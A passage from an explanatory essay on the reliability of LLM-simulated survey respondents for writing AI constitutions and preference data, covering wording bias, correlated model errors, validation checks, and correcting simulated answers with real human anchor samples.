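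The experiment was about shopping, and nobody knows whether the shared shift is as large for questions about how an AI should behave. Helm and Priebe warn that their estimates depend on the prompt and the personas. Some of the remarks also differ in more than phrasing. One is a request for running shoes and another for stylish sneakers, and a real shopper might well want only one of them. Such differences would make the models look more sensitive to neutral rewording than they are. But the fault in the standard tests doesn't depend on the exact size of the shift, and some shared shift was detectable in all nine models that could be measured.

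### What more wordings leave in place

Averaging over many wordings gives a better estimate of the model's answers across those wordings, but the public's answers may still be different. In the shoe experiment, Mistral 8B's personas preferred sneakers and Qwen 8B's preferred boots. All the personas in a simulated sample share a model as well as a question, so adding personas or wordings cannot average out the model's own bias.

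*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates the result with a question to which 40% of people would say yes but 60% of simulated respondents would. With six simulated answers or fewer, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18 answers onward, it is too narrow to include the true 40%, and adding more answers narrows it further around the wrong figure.

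Using several models might help, if their errors were independent. Studies of models that act as judges, choosing the better of two responses or classifying a text, suggest that they often aren't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth:

*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.39 on one dataset, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*φ*, so even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only 2.6.

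*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate than these judges on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding five of the weaker judges to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The questions had accepted answers, so these figures don't carry over directly to opinions. But a company that gets the same percentage from three leading models should not count it as three independent confirmations.

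### From vote shares to training targets

When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on the votes of their simulated citizen assembly, only six citizens voted on each question. If the wider simulated population is evenly split, the standard error of a six-vote share is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 6) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. That is more than twice the wording error in the illustration, so on any single question chance is the bigger problem. In training, the order reverses.

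The training loss is linear in the target *p*, the share of votes for the first option, so votes that scatter at random around the true share have the same average effect on the model as correct targets. For example, targets of 2/6 and 5/6 on two very similar questions together pull the model toward 0.58. Over the 10,196 training questions, independent errors of 20 points average out to about 0.2 points. But if a phrase adds 9 points to *p* every time it appears, the average target is also 9 points too high, and the loss is lowest when the model has learned the extra 9 points. With more training questions that contain the phrase, the model learns this error more reliably.

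Wording effects can average out, as the votes do, when the wording differs from question to question, but not when every question uses the same template. The assembly's template asked each citizen which state of the world they would "prefer", a word that might favour personal benefits such as receiving a kayak over public ones such as reducing poverty. Asking "Which would be better for the country?" might favour the public ones. Any such bias would affect every pair that compares a personal benefit with a public one.

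Wording could still bias the results even though GPT-4o's own preferences stayed steady under different phrasings, including when the question followed a long extract from a software project. Phrasings such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?" both ask the model for its own choice, so both would probably tilt its answers toward personal benefits.

The size of the error also depends on how the votes become a target. Suppose 54% of a large simulated sample would choose option A under an average wording, but the wording used lowers this to 45%. A soft target would move from 0.54 to 0.45, an error of 9 points, while a majority label would change from "A" to "B", the largest error possible. Under the illustrative figures, a single wording picked at random would reverse a 55% majority 29% of the time, a 60% majority 13% of the time and a 70% majority less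 than 1% of the time. With 20 wordings, even the 55% majority would be reversed less than 1% of the time.

The trained model learned from soft targets, and the assembly's majority labels were used only to score it. Preference data that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, however, records only which response won, not by how much. A dataset of such pairs built from simulated majorities would make a narrow and possibly accidental lead look like a clear preference.

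Many developers train a chatbot in two steps, first fitting a reward model that scores responses and then training the chatbot to score highly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what a shared bias would do there. Their subject is human raters whose judgment shifts under stress, and they offer an argument rather than an experiment, but the algebra applies to any shared shift. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters whose probability of preferring a response has shifted by *δ*, the overall preference moves by *fδ*, however many labels there are. With *f* = 0.20 and *δ* = 0.15, it moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and the gap between the two responses' rewards changes by

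Δ*r* = ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12

Under ideal training, the second step multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the favoured response by *e*^(Δ*r*/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model. With an illustrative *λ* of 0.1, the factor is 3.3, so a 3-point tilt in the labels more than triples the odds. The value of *f* is 1 when all the simulated respondents read the same wording.

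Experiments partly support the contrast between random and shared errors. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), researchers corrupted the ratings used to train a system that predicts people's preferences. The system still explained more than half of the variation in preferences when 30% of the ratings contained random noise. Systematic distortions did more damage. When they affected 50% of the ratings, the system explained less than 40% of the variation.

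*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for reward models trained on graded preferences. A systematic shift in the grades hardly affected them, but random labels did. Their score on a standard test fell from 0.80 when a quarter of the labels were random to 0.72 when three quarters were, where chance is 0.50. This is probably because the shift changed how strongly raters seemed to prefer a response more than it changed which response they preferred, and the test checks only which one they preferred. A wording effect may be harmless in the same way if it moves everyone from "much better" to "slightly better", but not if it moves people across the midpoint, because that changes which response they appear to prefer.

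### The wording of the principle itself

If the simulated answers go into a constitution instead, someone has to word each principle, and the trained model may react to that wording too. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 185 principles from sources that included Anthropic's constitution, statements by the public and psychological theories of values. They labelled a principle positive if it described what a response should contain and negative if it described what to avoid. A small model, Llama-3-8B, then used each principle to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations for which people's choices were known.

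The model agreed with people 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Positive principles had 1.27 times the odds of matching the human choice that negative principles had. For example, if a negative principle matched 55% of the time, an otherwise similar positive one should match about 61%.

After training, negatively phrased principles had the advantage instead. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and had Llama-3-8B compare its responses with those of the untrained model, one principle at a time. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. The trained model won 62% of comparisons on being cautious about medical advice but only 25% on putting humanity first, so training seems to have made its responses worse by the second principle.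 A company that chose the phrasing that best picks out the responses people like could end up with principles that its model follows badly.

This evidence about phrasing is only suggestive, because Kyrychenko and colleagues compared different principles rather than two wordings of the same one. The negative principles tended to be about caution and cultural sensitivity, while the positive ones tended to be about ethics and rights. Caution may be easier for models to learn, especially from the conversations about harmful requests used in this training. The lowest-scoring principle, which was about ethical sensitivity, was a negative one. To isolate the effect of phrasing, someone would have to write the same principle both ways and train a model on each version.

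The company's principle about the elderly man could read "Choose the response that best protects the user from fraud" or "Choose the response that is least likely to let the user be defrauded". The two wordings might train slightly different assistants. Adding more simulated respondents would not change this, because someone chooses between the two sentences after the votes have been counted.

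## Which checks can be run on a simulation without asking people?

A team can find many of a simulation's faults by rerunning it with small changes, which costs little, before paying for a survey. The checks below are in the order a team would run them. Only one involves people, a few readers who compare sentences, and none asks for opinions about AI.

### Fixing the plan in writing

The team first writes down what the simulation has to get right: the answer to one exact wording, the pattern across wordings, or a value that stays stable across them. It also writes down how the result will inform its decision. For the company asking about the elderly man's payment, the rule could be "The principle enters the constitution if at least 60% of the simulated sample supports it." The team needs such a rule to judge later whether a shift of five points matters.

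The plan also lists the exact model version, every prompt, the settings and the treatment of invalid answers. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) contains 14 such items, which a panel of 80 experts approved by vote. The checklist includes exact versions because a name like "ChatGPT" covers many different models. Comparing several models and considering whether the training data contained the test material are optional because neither received the required two-thirds of the vote. A company setting an AI's values should treat both as compulsory.

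A written plan makes it harder to keep adjusting the set-up until the result looks right. The team fails this check if a colleague can't repeat the run from the plan alone, or if the reported run departs from the plan without explanation. But Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a team could run a simulation privately and write the plan afterwards, whereas a plan registered before a survey is convincing because the answers don't exist yet.

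Researchers have proposed running the final analysis on the first suitable model released after the analysis plan is written. They tested this with 20 models on two tasks with known answers, one of which was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. The wait for a new model can be short, since six suitable models came out within about three months of the researchers' own plan.

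The team will probably need to revise its prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the plan twice, once before testing the instrument and again before the main run. The company could revise the prompts using practice questions and leave the payment question until the prompts are final. Registering a plan doesn't make a bad method good, though, even if the team follows the plan exactly.

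### Choosing the wordings

Next, the team writes several versions of the question before seeing any results. It needs at least six for the permutation test, and 20 would be better. A supporter and an opponent of the principle should both contribute, or all the versions may lean the same way.

The team then has to decide which versions are neutral. Helm and Priebe leave this to whoever runs the survey, but that person may be tempted to call a wording neutral only if it gave a convenient result. It is safer to show each pair to about ten readers in advance and ask, "Could a sensible person say yes to one of these and no to the other?" For "a day" and "24 hours", they will presumably say no. For "hold the payment" and "overrule him and hold the payment", several will probably say yes, and that pair then counts as a change of meaning. If the readers disagree about a pair, the team shouldn't use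 it as a neutral one.

Even when readers agree that two sentences mean the same, they can't judge whether the public would answer them the same way. Most readers would say that forbidding a speech and not allowing it are equivalent, yet Rugg's results for the two wordings differed by 21 points. The team should therefore exclude from the neutral set any phrases known to sway people.

### Rotating the options and looking for a spread

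With three answer options, three rotations put each option in each position once. The team should also swap the labels without moving the options, because a model may favour either the letter A or the top of the list, and only a separate swap can show which. People answering a written questionnaire slightly favour the first option, so a shift of a point or two between orders is tolerable, but a shift of ten points is a failure. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) reports that reversing the options in a small trial changed whether older or younger French adults came out as lonelier in GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated answers.

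Question order also affects people, so a simulation isn't necessarily faulty if its answers shift when the questions are reordered. But if the company's decision depends on which question came first, someone has to justify that order, and reordering alone can't show which order gives the right answer.

The team then screens for saturation, using a rule fixed in advance, such as Kang's 99% threshold. A team that can't read the probabilities can ask each simulated respondent the same question many times. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 answered several nuanced questions the same way nearly every time.

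Another sign is an answer option that no simulated respondent picks. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) found that 66 of 128 answer options received no votes from panels of up to 500 simulated respondents. On a list of life events, no simulated respondent reported marrying, having a child or being a victim of crime, although 2.5% to 3.9% of real people reported each. If 3% of the public would choose an option, the chance that none of 500 independent respondents would pick it is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in a million.

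When Doudkin used probabilities instead of definite choices, every option received some support, but on one set of questions the results were much less accurate. A spread of answers can also come from the wrong place. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that persona *i* says yes, and *p̄* the average over all personas. The variance of the answers then has two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = Var(*pᵢ*) + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

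The first term after the equals sign is disagreement between personas, and the second is chance variation within each one. If 600 personas always say yes and 400 always say no, all the variance is disagreement. If each of the 1,000 has a 60% chance of saying yes, all the variance is chance. Both samples show 60% support, but the second is equivalent to asking one undecided respondent 1,000 times. Raising the temperature adds chance variation, so it can hide saturation without making the simulated public more varied.

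### Placebos and positive controls

A placebo test changes something that shouldn't affect the answers. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) states the expectation that a model's answers to a value question shouldn't change drastically when the rewording leaves the meaning alone. To measure how far the neutral wordings move a simulation, the team can give each wording to a fresh sample of *N* respondents and calculate

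variance due to wording = *s*² − *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*N*

where *s*² is the variance of the yes shares across the wordings and *p̄* is now the average share. The subtracted part is what chance alone would produce. How much variation is acceptable depends on the decision. A typical shift of three points hardly matters for a principle with 85% support, but could settle the fate of one with 61%.

Some placebos have been tested on people. People answer "Do you favour X?" and "Do you favour or oppose X?" almost identically, so simulated respondents should too. Adding "the freedom" to the question about speeches against religion changed Germans' answers but not Icelanders', so the addition can serve as a placebo for simulated Icelanders and a positive control for simulated Germans.

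Placebos matter because models often show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of replications in which models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant among people. Some of those may be real effects that the human samples were too small to detect, but probably not most.

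A simulation that ignores the question altogether would pass every placebo test. The team therefore also needs positive controls, which are changes known to move people, such as "forbid" for "not allow" or "assistance to the poor" for "welfare". It should choose large effects, for a reason that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, explain. Suppose a simulation passes if its effect is within a margin *δ* of the human one, allowing for sampling error. A fake simulation that always predicts no effect will pass whenever

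|*b*| + 1.645 × *SE* < *δ*

where *b* is the human effect and *SE* its standard error. The American effect of "the freedom" in 1974 was 5.9 points. If its standard error was 2 points, the left side is 9.2, and the fake passes at a margin of 10. It can't pass on Rugg's question at that margin, because the effect alone is 21 points.

This weakness affects real evaluations. Shao and colleagues reanalyzed the 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4 predicted people's reactions well. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 effects, while predicting zero every time would have passed on 72. GPT-4 did respond to the texts, since it passed on 16 effects where the zero prediction failed, compared with about 1.6 expected from an unresponsive simulation with the same noise. But one can't tell this from its total number of passes.

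The team should check the direction and size of a positive control's effect separately. In one test by Shao and colleagues, simulated respondents read how many Americans want to fight global warming. This shifted their beliefs about other people's views in the right direction, but only about a fifth as far as it shifted real readers' beliefs.

The persona prompt also needs a positive control. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tried several versions of an instruction to answer consistently and found little difference between them. But the models were not ignoring the instruction, since agreement with the real person's answers fell below chance when the prompt asked for an *inconsistent* respondent. The company could likewise give the simulated Denise the opposite politics and see whether the answers change.

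One drawback of the classic questions is that models have probably read about them. When Shao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about one of the published experiments they were using, it recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the key figure. Neither recognising an experiment nor failing to recite its key figure is enough to show whether a model is copying the result.

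Newly written items help because the model has no published result to copy. The team could ask whether the law should "forbid" or "not allow" an assistant to read its user's messages, and write ten more pairs on other subjects. If a model reproduces the gap on Rugg's question but shows none on any of the new pairs, it has probably memorised the old result. One new pair wouldn't be enough because, when people answer, the gap between these verbs also varies from question to question and occasionally reverses. For the same reason, new items can't show whether a simulated gap is the right size until people have answered them too.

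### Repeating the run with other models and set-ups

A simulation that has passed the checks so far is still only one of many the team could have built. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) advises psychologists not to use models as participants, and recommends comparing several models and varying the prompts when they use models in other ways. A team choosing among four models, two persona formats, two question layouts and two ways of reading the answer has 32 possible set-ups. It should list them all in the plan, then run all of them or a random selection.

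The team then reports the lowest and highest results, the median, and the number of set-ups on each side of the cutoff. If support ranges from 51% to 74%, publishing only the median of 63% would hide that the principle falls below the cutoff in some reasonable set-ups. The team can exclude a set-up that was saturated or failed its positive controls, but not one whose result on the main question was merely odd.

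The public's real answer may lie outside this range, which isn't a margin of error. The range depends on which set-ups the team thought of, and models from different companies share many of their errors.

### Testing the decision itself

A company writing a constitution mainly needs to know whether a different wording would have changed which principles it includes. In the invented example below, a principle is included if at least 60% of simulated respondents support it, and each figure comes from a new sample of 1,000.

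| Wording of the principle | Readers' verdict | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant may hold a payment for a day if it suspects a scam. | original | 66%, in | 71%, in |
| The assistant may hold a payment for 24 hours if it suspects a scam. | neutral | 63%, in | 70%, in |
| If it suspects a scam, the assistant may hold a payment for a day. | neutral | 65%, in | 72%, in |
| The assistant may delay a payment by a day if it suspects a scam. | neutral | 57%, out | 69%, in |
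| The assistant may overrule the user and hold a payment for a day if it suspects a scam. | changes the meaning | 46%, out | 70%, in |

Across Models X and Y, the original wording and its three neutral rewordings give eight decisions, seven of which admit the principle. The exception is Model X's rejection when "delay" replaced "hold", which lowered its result from 66% to 57%, below the 60% cutoff. That drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the placebo test's formula, neutral rewording typically moves Model X's result by 3.7 points, which is more than the 2.75 points between its 62.75% average and the cutoff. Model Y's four results vary no more than chance would predict.

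Model Y looks like the better simulation, but it also gives 70% when the assistant overrules the user. This could mean that the simulated public doesn't mind, or that Model Y's answers hardly depend on the sentence's meaning. The positive controls help to show which. If Model Y also showed no gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", its steady results are no reason to trust it. On this evidence, the company should ask real people about the principle before adopting it.

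Many constitutions won't have a fixed cutoff for including statements. If the number of places is limited instead, as it was in Huang and colleagues' project, rewording one statement could push out another. To test for this, the team can pick one neutral wording of each statement at random, run the whole selection, and repeat both steps a thousand times. If a statement makes the list in 98% of runs, its inclusion depends little on wording. The team should mark a statement that makes it in only 54% as undecided in the constitution, or leave it out, because its inclusion depends largely on how it was phrased.

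For preference data, the team counts how often the winning response changes. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 winners change when the instruction asks which reply is "better" instead of which the person "prefers". If 600 of them switch to the more cautious reply and 600 switch away from it, the errors partly cancel in training. If 1,100 switch to the cautious reply and 100 switch away, the trained model will learn to be more cautious because of one word. The team could use the average vote share as a soft target for the unstable pairs, or have people judge them. Deleting them isn't a good remedy, because many will involve questions on which people are divided.

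A stable decision may still be based on the wrong reasons, and a principle far above the cutoff will look stable however badly the simulation handles wording.

### Software for running the variations

Free software can produce most of these variations. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package for giving questionnaires to language models, with a version that needs no programming. The package can reverse or shuffle the options and questions, change the labels, add three kinds of typo, replace words with synonyms and paraphrase whole questions. It also offers several ways of reading an answer and turns the output into usable data.

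A simulation can ask each question in a separate conversation, ask them one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in one prompt. With 16 questions and 7,530 personas, three runs of Llama-3.3-70B took about nine and a half hours when the questions came one after another and just over an hour and a half with a single prompt. The single prompt also matched the answers of demographic groups about 8% better than separate conversations did. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single prompt as a default when persona prompts are long, but advise testing it for each model and task.

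QSTN's variations include some that should change people's answers as well as some that shouldn't. Adding a middle option or removing "don't know" often changes what people say, so a team that treated every variation as a placebo would penalise a model for responding as the public does. The software also can't determine whether a paraphrase is neutral for people. The team still has to supply the readers, the positive controls and a decision rule.

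Other packages have some of the same functions. PromptSuite paraphrases and reformats prompts. EDSL runs whole surveys with language models, though Kreutner and colleagues say it gives researchers less control over the exact prompt.

### Stable and wrong

A simulation can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the public. The invented simulation whose support was always 12 points too high would pass the placebo tests and the positive controls, because every change in wording shifted its answers the same way it shifted the public's. The checks compare the simulation's answers with each other, so they can't detect an error that is the same in every answer.

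Li and colleagues' study of loneliness shows how checking only for stability can give a team confidence in a wrong answer. They asked models to answer as younger or older adults in four European countries, using three different opening sentences in the prompt. In France, Italy and Poland, Mistral Small 4's simulated older adults were lonelier than its simulated younger adults with all three openings, by an average of 0.93 to 1.37 points on a scale from 3 to 9. In the survey, younger adults were lonelier in all three countries, by 0.89 to 1.10 points.

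Averaging over wordings can also hide errors. For France, the errors in DeepSeek V4 Flash's estimate of the age gap were +0.55, −0.20 and −0.17 with the three openings, but they averaged +0.06. For Sweden, GPT-5.6 Terra's estimates of the gap ranged from −1.70 to +0.90. Their average of −0.47 had the right sign, although the highest estimate did not. The team should therefore publish the result for each wording next to the average.

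An average is most misleading when the wordings differ in meaning. Model X's average over all five wordings in the table is 59.4%, so the principle would narrowly miss the cutoff. If Model X is right, the simulated public mostly accepts an assistant that holds a suspicious payment and mostly rejects one that overrules its user, but the average makes this look like lukewarm support for one idea. The company would do better to ask two questions, one about holding a payment until the user confirms it and one about holding it after the user has insisted.

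## How should simulated answers be compared with real ones and corrected by them?

To find an error that affects all of a simulation's answers equally, a team needs a human anchor sample, which is a smaller set of real answers to the same questions, asked in the same words. The team can use the sample to measure how far the simulated percentages are from the real ones and to correct the simulated ones.

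### Accuracy when the wording stays the same

Two organisations that survey real people published large comparisons of simulated and real answers in 2026. One of them, Pew Research Center, tested "digital twins", which are simulated respondents modelled on particular people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys of these twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. False unanimity would be dangerous in a constitution because a company is least likely to check a principle that everyone seems to support.

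The other organisation, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it gains if simulation fails. But it published its prompts and question wordings and reported the successes too. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments. In the first, GPT-4o-mini answered three questions, playing each of 1,500 real respondents. It was about four points off on approval of President Trump, but on a less familiar question about housing rules it put the wrong side in the lead and gave almost no "don't know" answers. In the third, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on subjects such as health, education and technology, with an average error of 14.5 points.

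For the fourth experiment, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulation they could, called THESEUS. They drew 1,000 profiles from census data and used some 15,000 earlier interviews to guess each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then reasoned about each person and wrote a probability for every answer to 16 political questions. Their measure of error for a question with *K* options is

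average error = (1/*K*) Σ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|

where *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the simulated and real shares choosing option *k*. Over the 16 questions it came to 6.6 points.

This measure makes questions with many options look easier, because it divides the same total by a larger number. Multiplying it by *K*/2 gives the share of answers that would have to change for the two results to match. The last column of the table shows this share for seven of the questions.

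| Question | Options | Average error (points) | Answers in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party preferred for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| High-skill immigration | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Considering a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| How much people had heard about a US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

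On the first two questions, THESEUS was nearly as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people. Chance alone would put such a poll off by an average of 1.3 points on an option that half the public chooses. Morris and colleagues suggest that the simulation does well when party loyalty predicts the answer and when pollsters have published thousands of results for a model to learn from. Neither is true of a question about whether an AI assistant should report its user.

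In some respects, the test made it easier to match the real answers. The personas' political traits came from the same interviews as the real percentages they were compared with. The prompt also included expected rates of "don't know" answers, 2% to 5% for familiar questions and 18% to 35% for obscure ones, and named several of the tested subjects as examples. So some of the accuracy came from what the researchers already knew about people's answers, and a company asking a new question about AI wouldn't have that knowledge.

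Most attempts to improve THESEUS failed. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, as one would expect if the respondents share their errors. Combining GPT with Claude barely changed the error. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the simulated respondents all moved toward the national picture it presented. Reasoning step by step about the persona helped most, lowering the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

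In Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, the simulation did even worse on questions that let people tick several answers. It almost never ticked some options that more than 5% of people chose. A company that used simulated answers to find out which of ten things an assistant should never do could miss several of the public's concerns.

Elections give a benchmark that no survey company controls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two main candidates was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. In a two-candidate race, this equals an error of about 4.2 and 3.2 points in each candidate's share. The simulation did somewhat worse than the polls, even though simulations are better at forecasting votes than at anything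 else.

### Choosing what to compare with

An error of seven points is hard to judge without knowing how large a simpler method's error would be. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer questions from ten American and Canadian surveys as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average.

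This can happen even when a model knows which way the groups differ. Suppose that 46% of one group and 54% of an equally large one support a principle. Giving both groups the average of 50% is wrong by 4 points each time. A simulation that gives 38% and 62% has the direction right but is wrong by 8. More generally, if a group differs from the average by *d* points and the simulation makes that difference *k* times as large, its error is

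|*k* − 1| × *d*

compared with an error of *d* for the plain average. Describing the groups separately helps only if *k* is between 0 and 2, so a simulation that more than doubles every difference is worse than one that ignores the groups.

The three models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the people a company would most like to simulate, because they are harder to recruit.

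The studies differ on whether simulations exaggerate differences or flatten them. Pew's twins exaggerated them. THESEUS pulled each party's supporters toward an even split, with an average error of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Ratto found both patterns, depending on the topic. THESEUS's personas may partly explain its result. Morris and colleagues guessed party, ideology and past vote with separate models based on demographics and location, which would create too many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats. Their example persona is a "very liberal" independent who didn't vote.

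Errors for different groups can cancel out, so an accurate total may hide inaccurate results for the groups within it. In the first Verasight experiment, the simulated totals for familiar political questions were within four points of the real ones, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*.

Human samples vary too, so a fair comparison also requires an estimate of how closely two of them would agree. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who ran a survey about plant-based meat with three human samples in three successive weeks and generated 21 synthetic datasets alongside them. The synthetic answers could become surprisingly consistent from week to week without becoming equally good at reproducing the human answers.

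### Subtracting the error

Morris and colleagues mention training the model on survey data as a possible improvement, but object that new subjects would need new surveys, which defeats the purpose of simulating them. This objection holds if the purpose is to avoid asking anyone, but real answers can be part of the method if the purpose is to learn more from a small survey.

The main technique is called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few real observations with many predictions. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) extended it to simulated people in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. They treat human answers as the standard and simulated answers as observations that may or may not be informative. The corrected estimate is

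corrected share = simulated average − average of (simulated answer − real answer) in the anchor sample

In an invented example, a company asks whether an AI assistant should be allowed to report a safety defect that its user is hiding. It simulates 10,000 people, and 62% say yes. It also asks 400 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and 51% say yes. The company then simulates those 400 people from profiles that leave out their answers, and 60% of the simulated versions say yes. The simulation overestimates support among these 400 people by 9 points, so the company subtracts 9 points from the original 62% to get a corrected estimate of 53%.

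The same sum can be arranged differently:

corrected share = 51% + (62% − 60%) = 53%

This form starts with the real answers and adds only the simulation's estimate that the 400 people are slightly less favourable than the wider public. If the simulation is too high by the same amount for everyone, the excess appears in both the 62% and the 60% and cancels out.

Whether the result is more precise than the 400 interviews alone depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. Suppose the answers of the 400 people and their simulated versions compare like this:

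| | Simulated version says yes | Simulated version says no |
|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 180 | 24 |
| Person says no | 60 | 136 |

The two disagree for 84 people, or 21%. Write *h* for a real answer and *m* for a simulated one, each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. With *n* real people and *N* other simulated ones, the variance of the corrected share is

Var(*m* − *h*)/*n* + Var(*m*)/*N*

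The difference *m* − *h* is +1 or −1 for the 21% of people whose simulated and real answers differ and 0 for everyone else, and it averages 0.09. Its variance is therefore 0.21 − 0.09² = 0.202. Using 0.24 for Var(*m*), the estimate's total variance is 0.202/400 + 0.24/10,000, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The 400 interviews alone give a standard error of 2.5 points. The company would have needed about 473 interviews to get 2.3 points without simulation, so the 10,400 simulated answers improved precision about as much as 73 extra interviews would have.

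That is a small gain, but it costs very little. Simulating 10,400 prompts would cost about $5 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $24 with Claude Fable 5, at the prices Li, Wang and colleagues estimated for simulating the World Values Survey. Verasight puts the cost of 15,000 interviews on its own panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or roughly $4.50 each, so 73 interviews would cost about $330.

### When the simulation predicts individuals badly

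If the simulated versions often disagree with the people they represent, subtracting the average gap adds more noise than it removes. With these percentages, the gain in precision disappears when about 25% of the pairs disagree. When 40% disagree, the corrected estimate is only as precise as a survey of 249 people, so the company would have had a more precise estimate if it had ignored the simulation.

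It can avoid this loss by giving the simulated part less weight:

corrected share = human average + *λ* × (simulated average − simulated average in the anchor sample)

When *λ* (lambda) is 1, this is the full correction, and when it is 0, only the real answers count. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, show how to choose *λ* from the data. For a simple percentage, the best value is

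*λ* = *ρ* × (*σₕ*/*σₘ*) × *N*/(*N* + *n*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals, and *σₕ* and *σₘ* are their standard deviations. The effective number of interviews is then

*n* / (1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*))

which can't be smaller than *n*. In the example, *ρ* is 0.59 and the best *λ* is 0.58. The estimate becomes 52.2%, and the gain grows from 73 interviews to 199. The table shows other levels of disagreement, always with 51% of the real people and 60% of their simulated versions saying yes.

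| Pairs that disagree | Correlation | Interviews gained, full weight | Interviews gained, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 585 | 696 |
| 21% | 0.59 | 73 | 199 |
| 30% | 0.40 | −68 | 75 |
| 40% | 0.20 | −151 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −201 | 0 |

In practice the company has to estimate *λ* from the same 400 people, which adds a little error. With a very small anchor sample, the weighting could still make the estimate slightly less accurate.

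Real simulations are probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that simulated answers only weakly matched those of individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares people with twins built from their own earlier answers, reports an average correlation of about 0.2. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. At a correlation of 0.2, unlimited simulated answers would make 400 interviews only as informative as 417.

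Simulated answers can be more accurate on political questions, because party explains so much of how people respond. But in Verasight's first experiment, GPT-4o-mini predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump, and few questions are easier to predict than that one. Disagreement of 21% between simulated and real answers would be a good result for a new question about AI.

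Saturation removes the gain completely. If all the simulated respondents say yes, the simulated average is 100% both in the large sample and among the 400, so the two cancel out and the company is left with the 51% it got from real people. The correction at least makes such a simulation harmless, because without an anchor sample the simulation would have shown unanimous support.

### Who the real people are

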